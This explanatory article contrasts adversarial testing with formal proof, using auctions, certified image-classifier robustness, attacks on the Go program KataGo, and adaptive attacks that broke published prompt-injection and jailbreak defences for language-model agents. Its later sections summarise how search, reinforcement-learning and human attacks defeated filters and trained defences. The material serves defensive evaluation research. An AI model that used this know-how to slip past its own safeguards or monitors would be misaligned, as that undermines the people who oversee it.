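# Adversarial Testing and Formal Proof: What Each Can Establish About a Mechanism

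## What do a failed attack and a proof each claim?

A mechanism is a set of rules or a procedure that should keep some property even when the participants act selfishly or with hostility. Examples include an auction meant to draw honest bids from people who would rather pay less, a login protocol, and a filter meant to stop an AI model from giving out dangerous instructions. Roughgarden, in *How to Think About Mechanism Design*, defines a mechanism as a protocol that interacts with participants and determines a solution to an optimization problem, which fits auctions well. Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, used the term more broadly, for both circuits and programs.

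People can check a mechanism by attacking it to see whether it breaks, or by proving from its rules that no attack of a stated kind succeeds. Software engineers call these testing and verification. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes testing as running a system under several conditions while watching for defects, and verification as making a convincing case that it will behave properly across a very wide range of situations. A failed attack and a proof support very different claims, even though both can sound like "nobody can break it." An auction with a single item for sale shows the difference.

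### The second-price auction

Each bidder submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid, and everyone else pays nothing. Economists also call this a Vickrey auction. The winner's payoff is what the item is worth to them minus the price, and a loser's payoff is zero.

Making a definite claim about this auction requires a written specification and threat model. The specification states precisely what property the mechanism should have, which here is that no bidder can ever gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. A mechanism with that property is called strategyproof. The threat model lists what an adversary can know, do and spend. Here, the adversary is a single bidder who may know every rival's bid in advance and may bid any amount, but cannot change the rules or collude with other bidders.

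Sharma (2025) sets out the proof by cases in a few lines in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*. The item is worth *v* to the bidder, and the highest rival bid is *B*. If the bidder wins, the price is *B*, whatever the winning bid was. Roughgarden (2010) observes in *How To Think About Algorithmic Mechanism Design* that the bidder in effect faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The bid only determines whether the bidder accepts it.

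- If *v* is less than *B*, a truthful bid loses and the payoff is zero. Every other losing bid also pays zero, and a bid high enough to win buys for *B* something worth only *v*.
- If *v* is greater than *B*, a truthful bid wins and pays off *v* − *B*. Every other winning bid earns exactly the same, and a losing bid throws the profit away.
- If *v* equals *B*, winning and losing both pay zero, so no bid does better than any other.

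The argument doesn't depend on particular values of *v*, *B* or the number of bidders, so it holds for all values.

### A program that looks for a profitable lie

If nobody had thought of the proof, the auction house might build a simulated adversary, meaning a program, model or hired team that searches for a successful attack before real adversaries do. Suppose it uses a program that, in each round, draws a value for one bidder and bids for four rivals, all in whole dollars from 1 to 1,000. The program then tries a false bid for that bidder and records any gain over bidding truthfully. After 10,000 rounds, the largest recorded gain is zero.

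That result is correct and somewhat reassuring, but it covers 10,000 combinations and gives no reason to expect the same of any other. The auction house's software could contain a bug that charges the winner the third-highest rival bid whenever the two highest rival bids are exactly 640 and 639 dollars. A bidder who values the item at 500 could then bid 641, win, and pay perhaps 300. Four random rival bids produce that top pair about five times in a million draws, so 10,000 rounds have less than a one-in-twenty chance of triggering the bug even once.

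The proof above would not catch the bug either, because it covers the rules and not the code. This is one of several ways a proof can mislead. But anyone who tried to extend the proof to the code line by line would get stuck at the faulty line, whereas the search finds it only by luck.

### Worst-case loss lies between two bounds

Worst-case loss is the greatest harm or gain that any adversary within the threat model could achieve. If *A* is the set of all adversaries that the threat model allows, and *L*(*a*) is the loss that adversary *a* causes, then the worst-case loss is

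$$W = \max_{a \in A} L(a).$$

In an auction, the loss is what a bidder gains by misreporting instead of telling the truth, and regret is the most a bidder could gain this way.

A search tries some members of *A*. If one of them causes a loss of 39 dollars, *W* is at least 39, because a maximum cannot be smaller than one of the numbers it ranges over. A proof that no member of *A* causes a loss above *U* puts *W* at *U* or below. Together:

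$$L(\text{best attack found}) \le W \le U.$$

*W* is known only to lie between the two bounds. For the second-price auction, the proof gives *U* = 0, and an adversary can always tell the truth and gain nothing, so *W* is exactly zero. The failed search on its own gives only the lower bound of zero, which was already known before the program ran.

The same program succeeds almost at once on a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. If the item is worth $100 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $60, a truthful bidder wins, pays $100 and earns nothing, while bidding $61 wins and earns $39. This one trial proves that the auction is not strategyproof and that the bidder's regret is at least $39. Regret is also at most $100, because bidding truthfully always earns zero and nobody pays a negative price. More searching raises the lower bound to $98, which the bidder earns by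 bidding $2 against a highest rival bid of $1. A more careful proof reduces the upper bound to $98 as well, since no winner can pay less than $2 if ties go to the rival. Failing this specification does not make the first-price auction a bad way to sell things, and sellers use it often.

In practice, a gap tends to remain between the error rate that attacks demonstrate and the maximum that a proof guarantees. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports both figures for a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The attacker knows the network completely and may change each pixel of an image by at most 0.1. The network got 4.2% of untouched images wrong, and a strong attack raised that to about 15%. The paper's certificate, a computed guarantee that covers every permitted attack, showed that the error could not exceed 35%. The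 certificate works image by image, so of the 10,000 test images, the network demonstrably fails on about 1,500, no permitted change can fool it on 6,500, and the other 2,000 or so are unknown.

The ceiling depends on the proof method as well as on the network. When Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the same network with a rival method, they got a ceiling of 99%, which is almost uninformative, even though the network was just as robust as before.

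The floor depends on the attacker's skill in the same way. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that any adversary gives a lower bound on the true risk, and they call the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to the adversary. This gap can be very large. One defence for image classifiers, which cleans up each picture before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used, but a better search reduced the same defence's accuracy to 0%.

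An attack can provide evidence that a proven privacy guarantee is false. Differential privacy is a mathematical promise that the output of a computation barely depends on any one person's data. A number, ε, measures the possible leakage, and every differentially private algorithm should come with a proof of an upper bound on ε. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), these bounds can be quite loose, and bugs in the analysis or the deployment can make them false. Auditors therefore attack the algorithm. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) describes a game in which a coin flip picks one of two neighbouring datasets, the algorithm runs on it, and a decoder guesses from the output which dataset was used. The decoder's error rates over many rounds give a lower bound on ε. This lower bound is a statistical estimate with a confidence level, so if it is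 above the proven upper bound, the guarantee probably does not hold.

A large gap between the lower bound from an attack and the upper bound from a proof is harder to interpret. The proof may be loose, or the attack may be weak. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) acknowledges that auditors cannot always find the best attack, because the search space is typically infinite.

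### One counterexample against any number of successes

"No attack succeeds" is a universal claim that for every *a* in *A*, the loss stays within the limit. Its negation is that the loss exceeds the limit for at least one *a*, so a single successful attack disproves the universal claim. A list of failed attacks, however long, proves the claim only if it includes every attack in *A*.

Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", which no number of white swans can verify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. Similarly, failing to find an attack does not establish that none exists. But Popper was writing about nature, whose rules nobody can look up. People write a mechanism's rules themselves and can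 reason from them to every case at once, as in the second-price proof, which requires no inspection of individual auctions.

Dijkstra considered a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but it has to get every one right because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. As a corollary, he wrote that tests of a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". This often-quoted line applies to a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, with too many cases to run through, but that condition is lost when the line is quoted alone.

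Testing every case is a proof when there are few enough cases to test. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* states this exception and adds that one can also narrow the claim to fit the tests, for instance by promising only that a function works for any date within 10,000 years of today. That is about 7.3 million dates, which a computer can easily test.

The whole-dollar auction is finite too. One value, one false bid and four rival bids, each with 1,000 possibilities, make 10<sup>18</sup> combinations, which would take over 30,000 years to check at a million a second. But someone who has read the rules knows that only the highest rival bid matters, which leaves a billion combinations, or about 17 minutes of checking. Dijkstra recommended this approach, which he called taking the structure of the mechanism into account. The shortcut is itself a small piece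 of proof, and it has to be true of whatever is being tested. It would be false for the software with the slip at 640 and 639, so the 17-minute check could pass without reaching the fault.

### Not found, rare, nonexistent

"We found no attack", "attacks are rare" and "no attack exists" are different claims and should not be treated as the same, though they often are. The first means that particular adversaries tried and failed. The second means that at most a certain share of uses fail when uses are drawn from a specified distribution. Only the third covers every adversary in the threat model.

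Testers can miss attacks even when they are common. Uesato and colleagues reduced the image-cleaning defence's accuracy to zero, so failures existed throughout the test set, but the original evaluation had missed most of them. A series of trials without a failure puts a numerical limit on the failure rate when the trials are drawn at random from the conditions of later use, but attack searches rarely sample this way.

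A mechanism that rarely fails is still not safe against someone who can choose its inputs. The error at 640 and 639 would almost never affect honest bidders, but a bidder who has read the code and can see the rival bids will wait for it. Goodfellow and Papernot hold that testing cannot give a security guarantee because an attacker can send inputs that differ from the tested ones. Finding *n* failing inputs establishes that there are at least *n*, but an engineer needs an upper bound. Yet their post also recommends CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, and says that a high score against one of them "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". The score shows only that this attack, run in this way, did not often succeed.

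Proof is not always the better method. In *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, Brucker (2016) objects to using Dijkstra's remark to treat verification as the ideal and testing as a necessary evil, and asks readers which aircraft they would take. *Complementary validation* (2008) stresses that humans write proofs and make mistakes in them, and recalls Donald Knuth's warning about one of his programs, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." It advises asking how probable errors are instead of whether they are possible. That advice is sound for a part that fails by chance, where passengers need a low failure rate, but much weaker against an opponent who looks for the improbable case. For that situation, Uesato and colleagues propose asking whether the search would have found a flaw if there were one, which is easier to reason about in advance than whether a flaw exists.

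## How much can a simulated adversary miss?

Someone who runs an unsuccessful search for attacks rarely learns what it missed, because that requires knowing the true worst case. Two fields provide exceptions. For small auctions run by neural networks, a solver can compute the most profitable false bid exactly, so researchers can compare it with what the search found. For programs that play the board game Go, researchers have repeatedly found winning attacks on versions that earlier attacks could no longer beat.

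### Auctions run by neural networks

In 1981 Roger Myerson worked out which strategyproof auction earns a seller the most from a single item. Finding the best auction for several items is much harder, and in 2020 it was still unknown even for two bidders and two items. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to serve as the auction. Their network, RegretNet, takes all the bids as input and outputs each bidder's chance of winning each item and each bidder's payment. Training adjusts the network to raise revenue on randomly drawn valuations while pushing regret towards zero.

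Write $v_i$ for what the items are worth to bidder $i$, $v_{-i}$ for the other bidders' valuations, and $u_i$ for bidder $i$'s payoff. The bidder's regret is then

$$\text{rgt}_i(v) = \max_{b_i} u_i(b_i, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i}),$$

or the best possible payoff minus the honest one. Dütting and colleagues average this over the distribution of valuations. Regret is never negative, so if every combination of valuations can occur, an average of zero means that the auction is strategyproof.

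The maximum is hard to compute because a bidder can choose from infinitely many bids. RegretNet's training approximates it by gradient ascent, which starts from the honest bid and repeatedly makes a small change in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. This simulated adversary can get stuck at a bid that no small change improves, even though a very different bid would pay more. The regret it computes is therefore a lower bound on the true regret.

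*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gradient search with an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit in a typical network passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A variable that is either 0 or 1 can record which case applies, and the rest of the network is then linear. The solver works through the combinations of cases, discarding groups that cannot beat the best bid found so far, until it has proved that no better bid exists.

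Curry and colleagues first had to replace two of RegretNet's smooth functions with similar ones made of straight segments. Building in the rule that an honest bidder never pays more than the winnings are worth was also a problem, because it multiplies variables together and slows the solver. They built the rule into some networks and trained others with only a penalty for breaking it. The penalty worked fairly well. The one-bidder network broke the rule on about 5.5% of valuations, by tiny amounts.

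Each item was worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder, so with two items no bidder could gain more than 2. The table gives the average regret of the first bidder. "Faster solving" marks networks with an extra training term that makes the integer program easier to solve.

| Auction | Payment rule | Gradient search | Integer program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Built in | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.73 |
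| 1 bidder, 2 items | Built in, faster solving | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Penalty, faster solving | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.84 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Built in | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.64 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Built in, faster solving | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.63 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Penalty, faster solving | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.53 |

The gradient search took 1,000 steps per valuation and still missed between a sixth and almost half of the average gain available from lying. The search ran on 3,000 random sets of valuations and the solver on 1,000 different ones, but the difference in samples can't explain the gap. In the fourth row, the two averages differ by 0.005, while the reported spreads imply standard errors of about 0.0002 and 0.0005.

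The shortfall probably has two causes. The best false bid was often far from the honest one, so a search that moves in small steps could easily stop too early. The networks had also trained against a shorter version of this search. Training favours auctions in which gradient ascent finds little to gain, so gradient ascent is a poor test of the result. A different search might do better, so the ratios shouldn't be carried over to other mechanisms.

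A few sets of valuations also had a regret of around 0.1, several times the mean. With one bidder and two items, the best strategyproof auction earns 0.55 on average. The learned auctions earned between 0.568 and 0.593, so they could not have been strategyproof.

### From one set of valuations to all of them

Each of these certificates covers only one bidder and one set of valuations, so even a thousand of them guarantee nothing about another set. In the fourth row of the table, a certificate took 14 seconds on average, so a thousand took nearly four hours. With two bidders and three items, the average rose to 161 seconds.

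Statistics can extend the result from a sample to a distribution. Dütting and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average regret over the whole distribution exceeds the average over a random sample by no more than a stated amount. That amount depends on how many different auctions the network could represent, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The theorem assumes that someone has found the best false bid for every sampled set of valuations. Gradient ascent doesn't do that, so plugging its figures into the theorem doesn't produce an upper bound. Exact certificates would satisfy the assumption, and Curry and colleagues suggest combining them with the theorem.

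For simpler auctions, a plain grid search can be enough. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) studies auctions that are not strategyproof, such as the first-price auctions many online advertising exchanges use. For each pair of true value and false bid on a grid, its method averages the gain from lying over *N* samples of the other bidders' valuations. The largest average is the estimate.

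The best lie may fall between two grid points, and payoffs in an auction jump when a bid passes the highest rival bid. Balcan and colleagues show that these jumps are usually spread out, so that only a few of the *N* sampled payoffs jump within any one small interval. They call this property dispersion, and it means that moving to the nearest grid point barely changes the average payoff. For a first-price auction with one item, the error of the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*, so halving it takes about four times as many samples.

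The estimate measures how much a bidder can gain on average by lying without knowing the rivals' bids. Balcan and colleagues exclude the worst case over all rival bids because it cannot be measured by sampling from a distribution. For example, the faulty second-price software from the previous section undercharges the winner when the top two rival bids are exactly $640 and $639. With four random rivals, a bidder who can't see their bids gains at most about a tenth of a cent on average from the fault, while one who can see them might gain over $600.

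Some learned auctions can now be proved strategyproof for all possible bids. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, verify auctions for a single item with up to five bidders. They use Myerson's result that an auction with no randomness is strategyproof if raising a winning bid never makes it lose and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. The verifier can therefore search for a winning bidder who would lose by bidding more against the same rival bids, rather than compare payoffs. It uses an integer program that treats the rivals' bids as variables, so a single run covers all of them. With *n* bidders it takes *n*<sup>2</sup> runs, and if none finds a violation, the auction is strategyproof.

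When a run finds a counterexample, Guo and colleagues use it as a training example. If retraining fails, a repair step raises the winner's price to the bid above which that bidder always wins, and cancels the sale if the winner bid less than that. They also replaced the learned payments in a single-item version of RegretNet with the correct ones, computed from the allocation, and ran the verifier on the resulting auctions, all of which passed.

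This works only for very small networks. The RegretNet versions had two layers of 50 units, and with five bidders each took between 21 and 100 minutes to verify. Their revenue with five bidders was on average 2.8% below an upper bound, worse than the 2.4% for an ordinary second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price. The smaller networks that Guo and colleagues designed came within 0.9% of the bound. The method doesn't apply to the two-item auctions that Curry and colleagues studied, because it depends on Myerson's result for a single item.

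Guo and colleagues also propose auditing an existing mechanism by training a small network to imitate it and then verifying the network. This would be a poor audit on their own evidence, since many of their networks passed even though the rule they imitated was not strategyproof. The networks were too small to copy the rule's faults.

### Programs that play Go

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play guarantees a certain result. A program's exploitability is how far it falls below that result against the best possible opponent. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so nobody can compute the best opponent. Researchers can train an opponent instead, and its results give a lower bound on exploitability.

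In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by looking ahead. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it looks ahead. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their adversary learned only from games against a frozen copy of KataGo.

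The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without look-ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, so a tester who stopped there would have found no weakness in it.

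They trained a new adversary against the patched program instead. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes it far stronger than the best human players. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, then captures the ring. More look-ahead helped KataGo only a little. At ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games.

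Human amateurs can beat the adversary. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with it. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include positions from the ring attack. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using 32 visits. After the adversary trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, which was then using 4,096 visits.

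*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stronger defences would hold, starting with newer KataGo networks that had trained longer on ring positions. A retrained ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and another won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The paper also reported an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An adversary that exploited it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo looked further ahead.

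For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all eight attackers it had trained against, but the ninth attacker won 42% of games against it, even at 65,536 visits. They also trained a new attacker without exposing it to the intermediate defenders, using less than 5% of the computing power used for the final defender. This attacker won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits.

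| Defence | Wins for the attack it was built to stop | Wins for a new or retrained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | 0% | 100% (no look-ahead) |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% (512 visits) |

The nine rounds also show how a weak search can make a defence look strong. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly, which suggested that the defenders in those rounds were more robust. The ninth attacker beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

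Tseng and colleagues' third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Ring attacks beat that too, so the original network design can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since an opponent with the same blind spots never exploits them. In self-play, KataGo serves as its own simulated adversary, and it missed a weakness that amateurs can easily learn to avoid.

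The defences did make new attacks harder to train, and the final defender was harder to beat than the original KataGo when it looked far ahead. Wang and colleagues suggested that with much more of this training, finding attacks might take too much compute. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, when 17 months of training on known attacks had not removed the weakness. The experiments don't show how well later networks would resist attacks.

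### When a finite search bounds the worst case

A search that tries finitely many attacks can put an upper bound on the worst-case loss *W* if it meets two conditions. Every permitted attack must be within some distance *δ* of one that the search tried, and the loss must change by at most *K* for each unit of distance. The worst attack then has a tested neighbour whose loss is at most *Kδ* smaller, so

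$$L(\text{best attack found}) \le W \le L(\text{best attack found}) + K\delta.$$

Suppose the best attack found gains $39, every permitted attack is within 50 cents of a tested one, and changing an attack by a dollar changes the gain by at most $2. Then no permitted attack can gain more than $40. This limit doesn't apply to the faulty auction software, because changing a rival's bid by one dollar can change the price by hundreds of dollars.

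*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) works out a version of this for text. The target is FinBERT, a program that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. An attacker rewords a sentence to change its label, and a second language model measures how much the meaning has changed. That change can't exceed a limit *η*.

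For small changes, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat both models as linear. Let *s* be the furthest that one unit of budget can move FinBERT's score towards a different label, so the worst case is *ηs*. Now suppose that every change costing up to *η* − *δ* is within *δ* of some candidate the search tried. The worst of those changes moves the score by (*η* − *δ*)*s*. The nearest candidate is still within the budget and falls short by at most *δs*. The largest movement *D* that the search finds therefore satisfies

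$$(\eta - 2\delta)s \le D \le \eta s.$$

If *δ* is a tenth of the budget and no candidate changes the label, then no change within 80% of the budget can do so, as long as the linear approximation holds.

With *δ* at a tenth of the budget, each extra dimension in which a sentence can vary multiplies the number of candidates needed by roughly ten. The smallest model in one of the paper's two set-ups has 32 dimensions, so it needs around 10<sup>32</sup> candidates. Someone who knows FinBERT's internals can test far fewer by computing the most damaging direction and trying about ten points along it. This shortcut is like knowing that only the highest rival bid matters in a second-price auction.

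Real searches cover far less than this. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari generated paraphrases of 185 sentences, typically about 35 for each. Trying four paraphrases per sentence changed the label for at most 11% of sentences, trying 25 raised that to 31%, and trying all of them raised it to 39%. The linear model predicted 97%. Part of the difference is the model's error, since labels took larger changes to flip than it predicted. Coverage was also very poor. Along the most damaging direction, the largest gap between neighbouring candidates was typically still about 83% of the budget.

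Adding more paraphrases might not fix this. In a related test, the linear approximation matched FinBERT's behaviour only up to a budget of about 0.03, while every real paraphrase needed a budget of at least about 0.25. Even with a dense set of paraphrases, a guarantee could therefore hold for the approximation but establish very little about FinBERT.

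## Why do defences that passed their tests keep being broken?

Testing only a few of the possible attacks is a bigger problem because attackers don't choose theirs at random. They study the mechanism and look for its weak points, like a bidder who knows about the faulty auction software and waits for rival bids of $640 and $639. Security researchers call an attack designed to defeat a particular defence an adaptive attack.

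Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an adversary also needs only one attack that works. Failed attempts often take little effort, so the adversary can keep trying.

AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, are a common target. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads while working for someone else. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes results that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.5. In coding tasks, injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The model therefore resisted about 95% of single attempts but failed most of the time when the attacker could try a hundred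 times. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred 99%. The real figures are lower, which suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

The 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this principle to machine learning and recommends testing a defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The defender may still keep a key secret, because a key, unlike a design, is easy to replace if it leaks. When Athalye and colleagues attacked defences that use random numbers, for instance, they assumed the attacker knew how the defence draws the numbers but not which numbers it would draw.

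### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers proposed many defences against them, and three studies later checked whether the published defences worked.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers on the subject, and defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One method gave a digit classifier an extra "adversarial" category and trained it on attack images. It caught 98.5% of attacks by an adversary who didn't know about it, but an adversary who did know beat it every time by changing the images only about 10% more than was needed without the defence.

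Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full knowledge, but gave no proof for any of them. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, as the search for false bids does, adjusting pixels to raise the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. Some used operations with no gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

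Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly by approximating the gradients. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attack images. One of them still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly under attack. Four of the broken defences, used on their own, classified between 0% and 9% of the same photographs correctly under the same attack limit.

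By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether this had solved the problem. They picked 13 defences from leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas and got around all 13, although almost all the designers had run their own adaptive attacks. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the designers'. They sent their results to the designers, and all but one group replied. Every group that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

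Many designers reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Others set the attack's search to maximise a score that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Incentives probably contributed too, because a designer whose attack fails has a publishable result and little reason to look for a better attack.

The three studies covered 32 defences and broke 30 at least partly. The targets were not chosen for being easy to break, so selection is unlikely to explain why so many broke. The 30 include defences that retained some value, because Tramèr and colleagues set out only to show that the defences were less robust than claimed.

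Adaptive attacks now seem at least partly automatable, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts and tunes them to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best standard set of attacks, and it did about as well or better on the rest.

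Adversarial training has lasted better than the other approaches. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it among the defences that withstand adaptive tests, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of change left out of training.

### Twelve defences for language models

Designers of defences for language models went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 of these defences. Some are meant to stop prompt injections and others jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

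The attacks fell into four families. Gradient attacks adapted the method used on images. Reinforcement learning attacks trained a model on which of its attempts had scored well. Search attacks used a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Finally, more than 500 human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
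|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised wording to the prompt | 96% and 98%, with two methods |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Succeeded in every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
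| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching did very little against either the fixed attacks or the search. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 30% against no defence. The search succeeded 99% and 95% of the time, compared with 100% against no defence. These two defences seem to show the largest change, from success rates as low as 1% with the fixed attacks to above 95% with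 the search, but rates that low appeared only with underlying models that already resisted the fixed attacks.

GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The fixed attacks never worked on it, with or without a defence. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures, but they didn't test that. PIGuard held up better than the other filters, but with it in place Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

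The MELON defence was easier to break when the attacking model had information about it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model was unaware of the defence, and 95% of the time when it had details of the method and its implementation.

The human competitors beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because many people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most submissions failed. At most 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded on any model, so an average per submission would have made the defence look strong, but competitors still produced 69 successful attacks on it.

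These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one and often used the benchmark from its original paper. That is a fair way to test whether a defence can be beaten, since a real adversary would also choose the attack. They didn't set out to study how hard each defence is to break, but they do report that successful searches on AgentDojo took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

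### Defences tested adaptively in 2026

Several teams have since run adaptive tests. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Checking a response for a known secret is a much narrower task than recognising every malicious instruction, so this result may not apply to other uses.

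Adaptive attacks don't always break a defence completely. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On a small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against the defences that had done best against fixed attacks. One of those defences was MetaSecAlign, for which Nasr and colleagues reported a 96% success rate. The two studies used different underlying models and attackers, so the lower figure may reflect a weaker attack.

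*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tests a proven rule, that injected text can never authorise an action, alongside a defence supported only by test results. No attacker broke the rule in 30 scenarios, while the other defence weakened modestly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that earlier adaptive tests of defences for web-browsing agents were limited in scope. One defence had faced only text-based attacks, and another had faced no attacks tailored to it.

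### Signs of a weak attack

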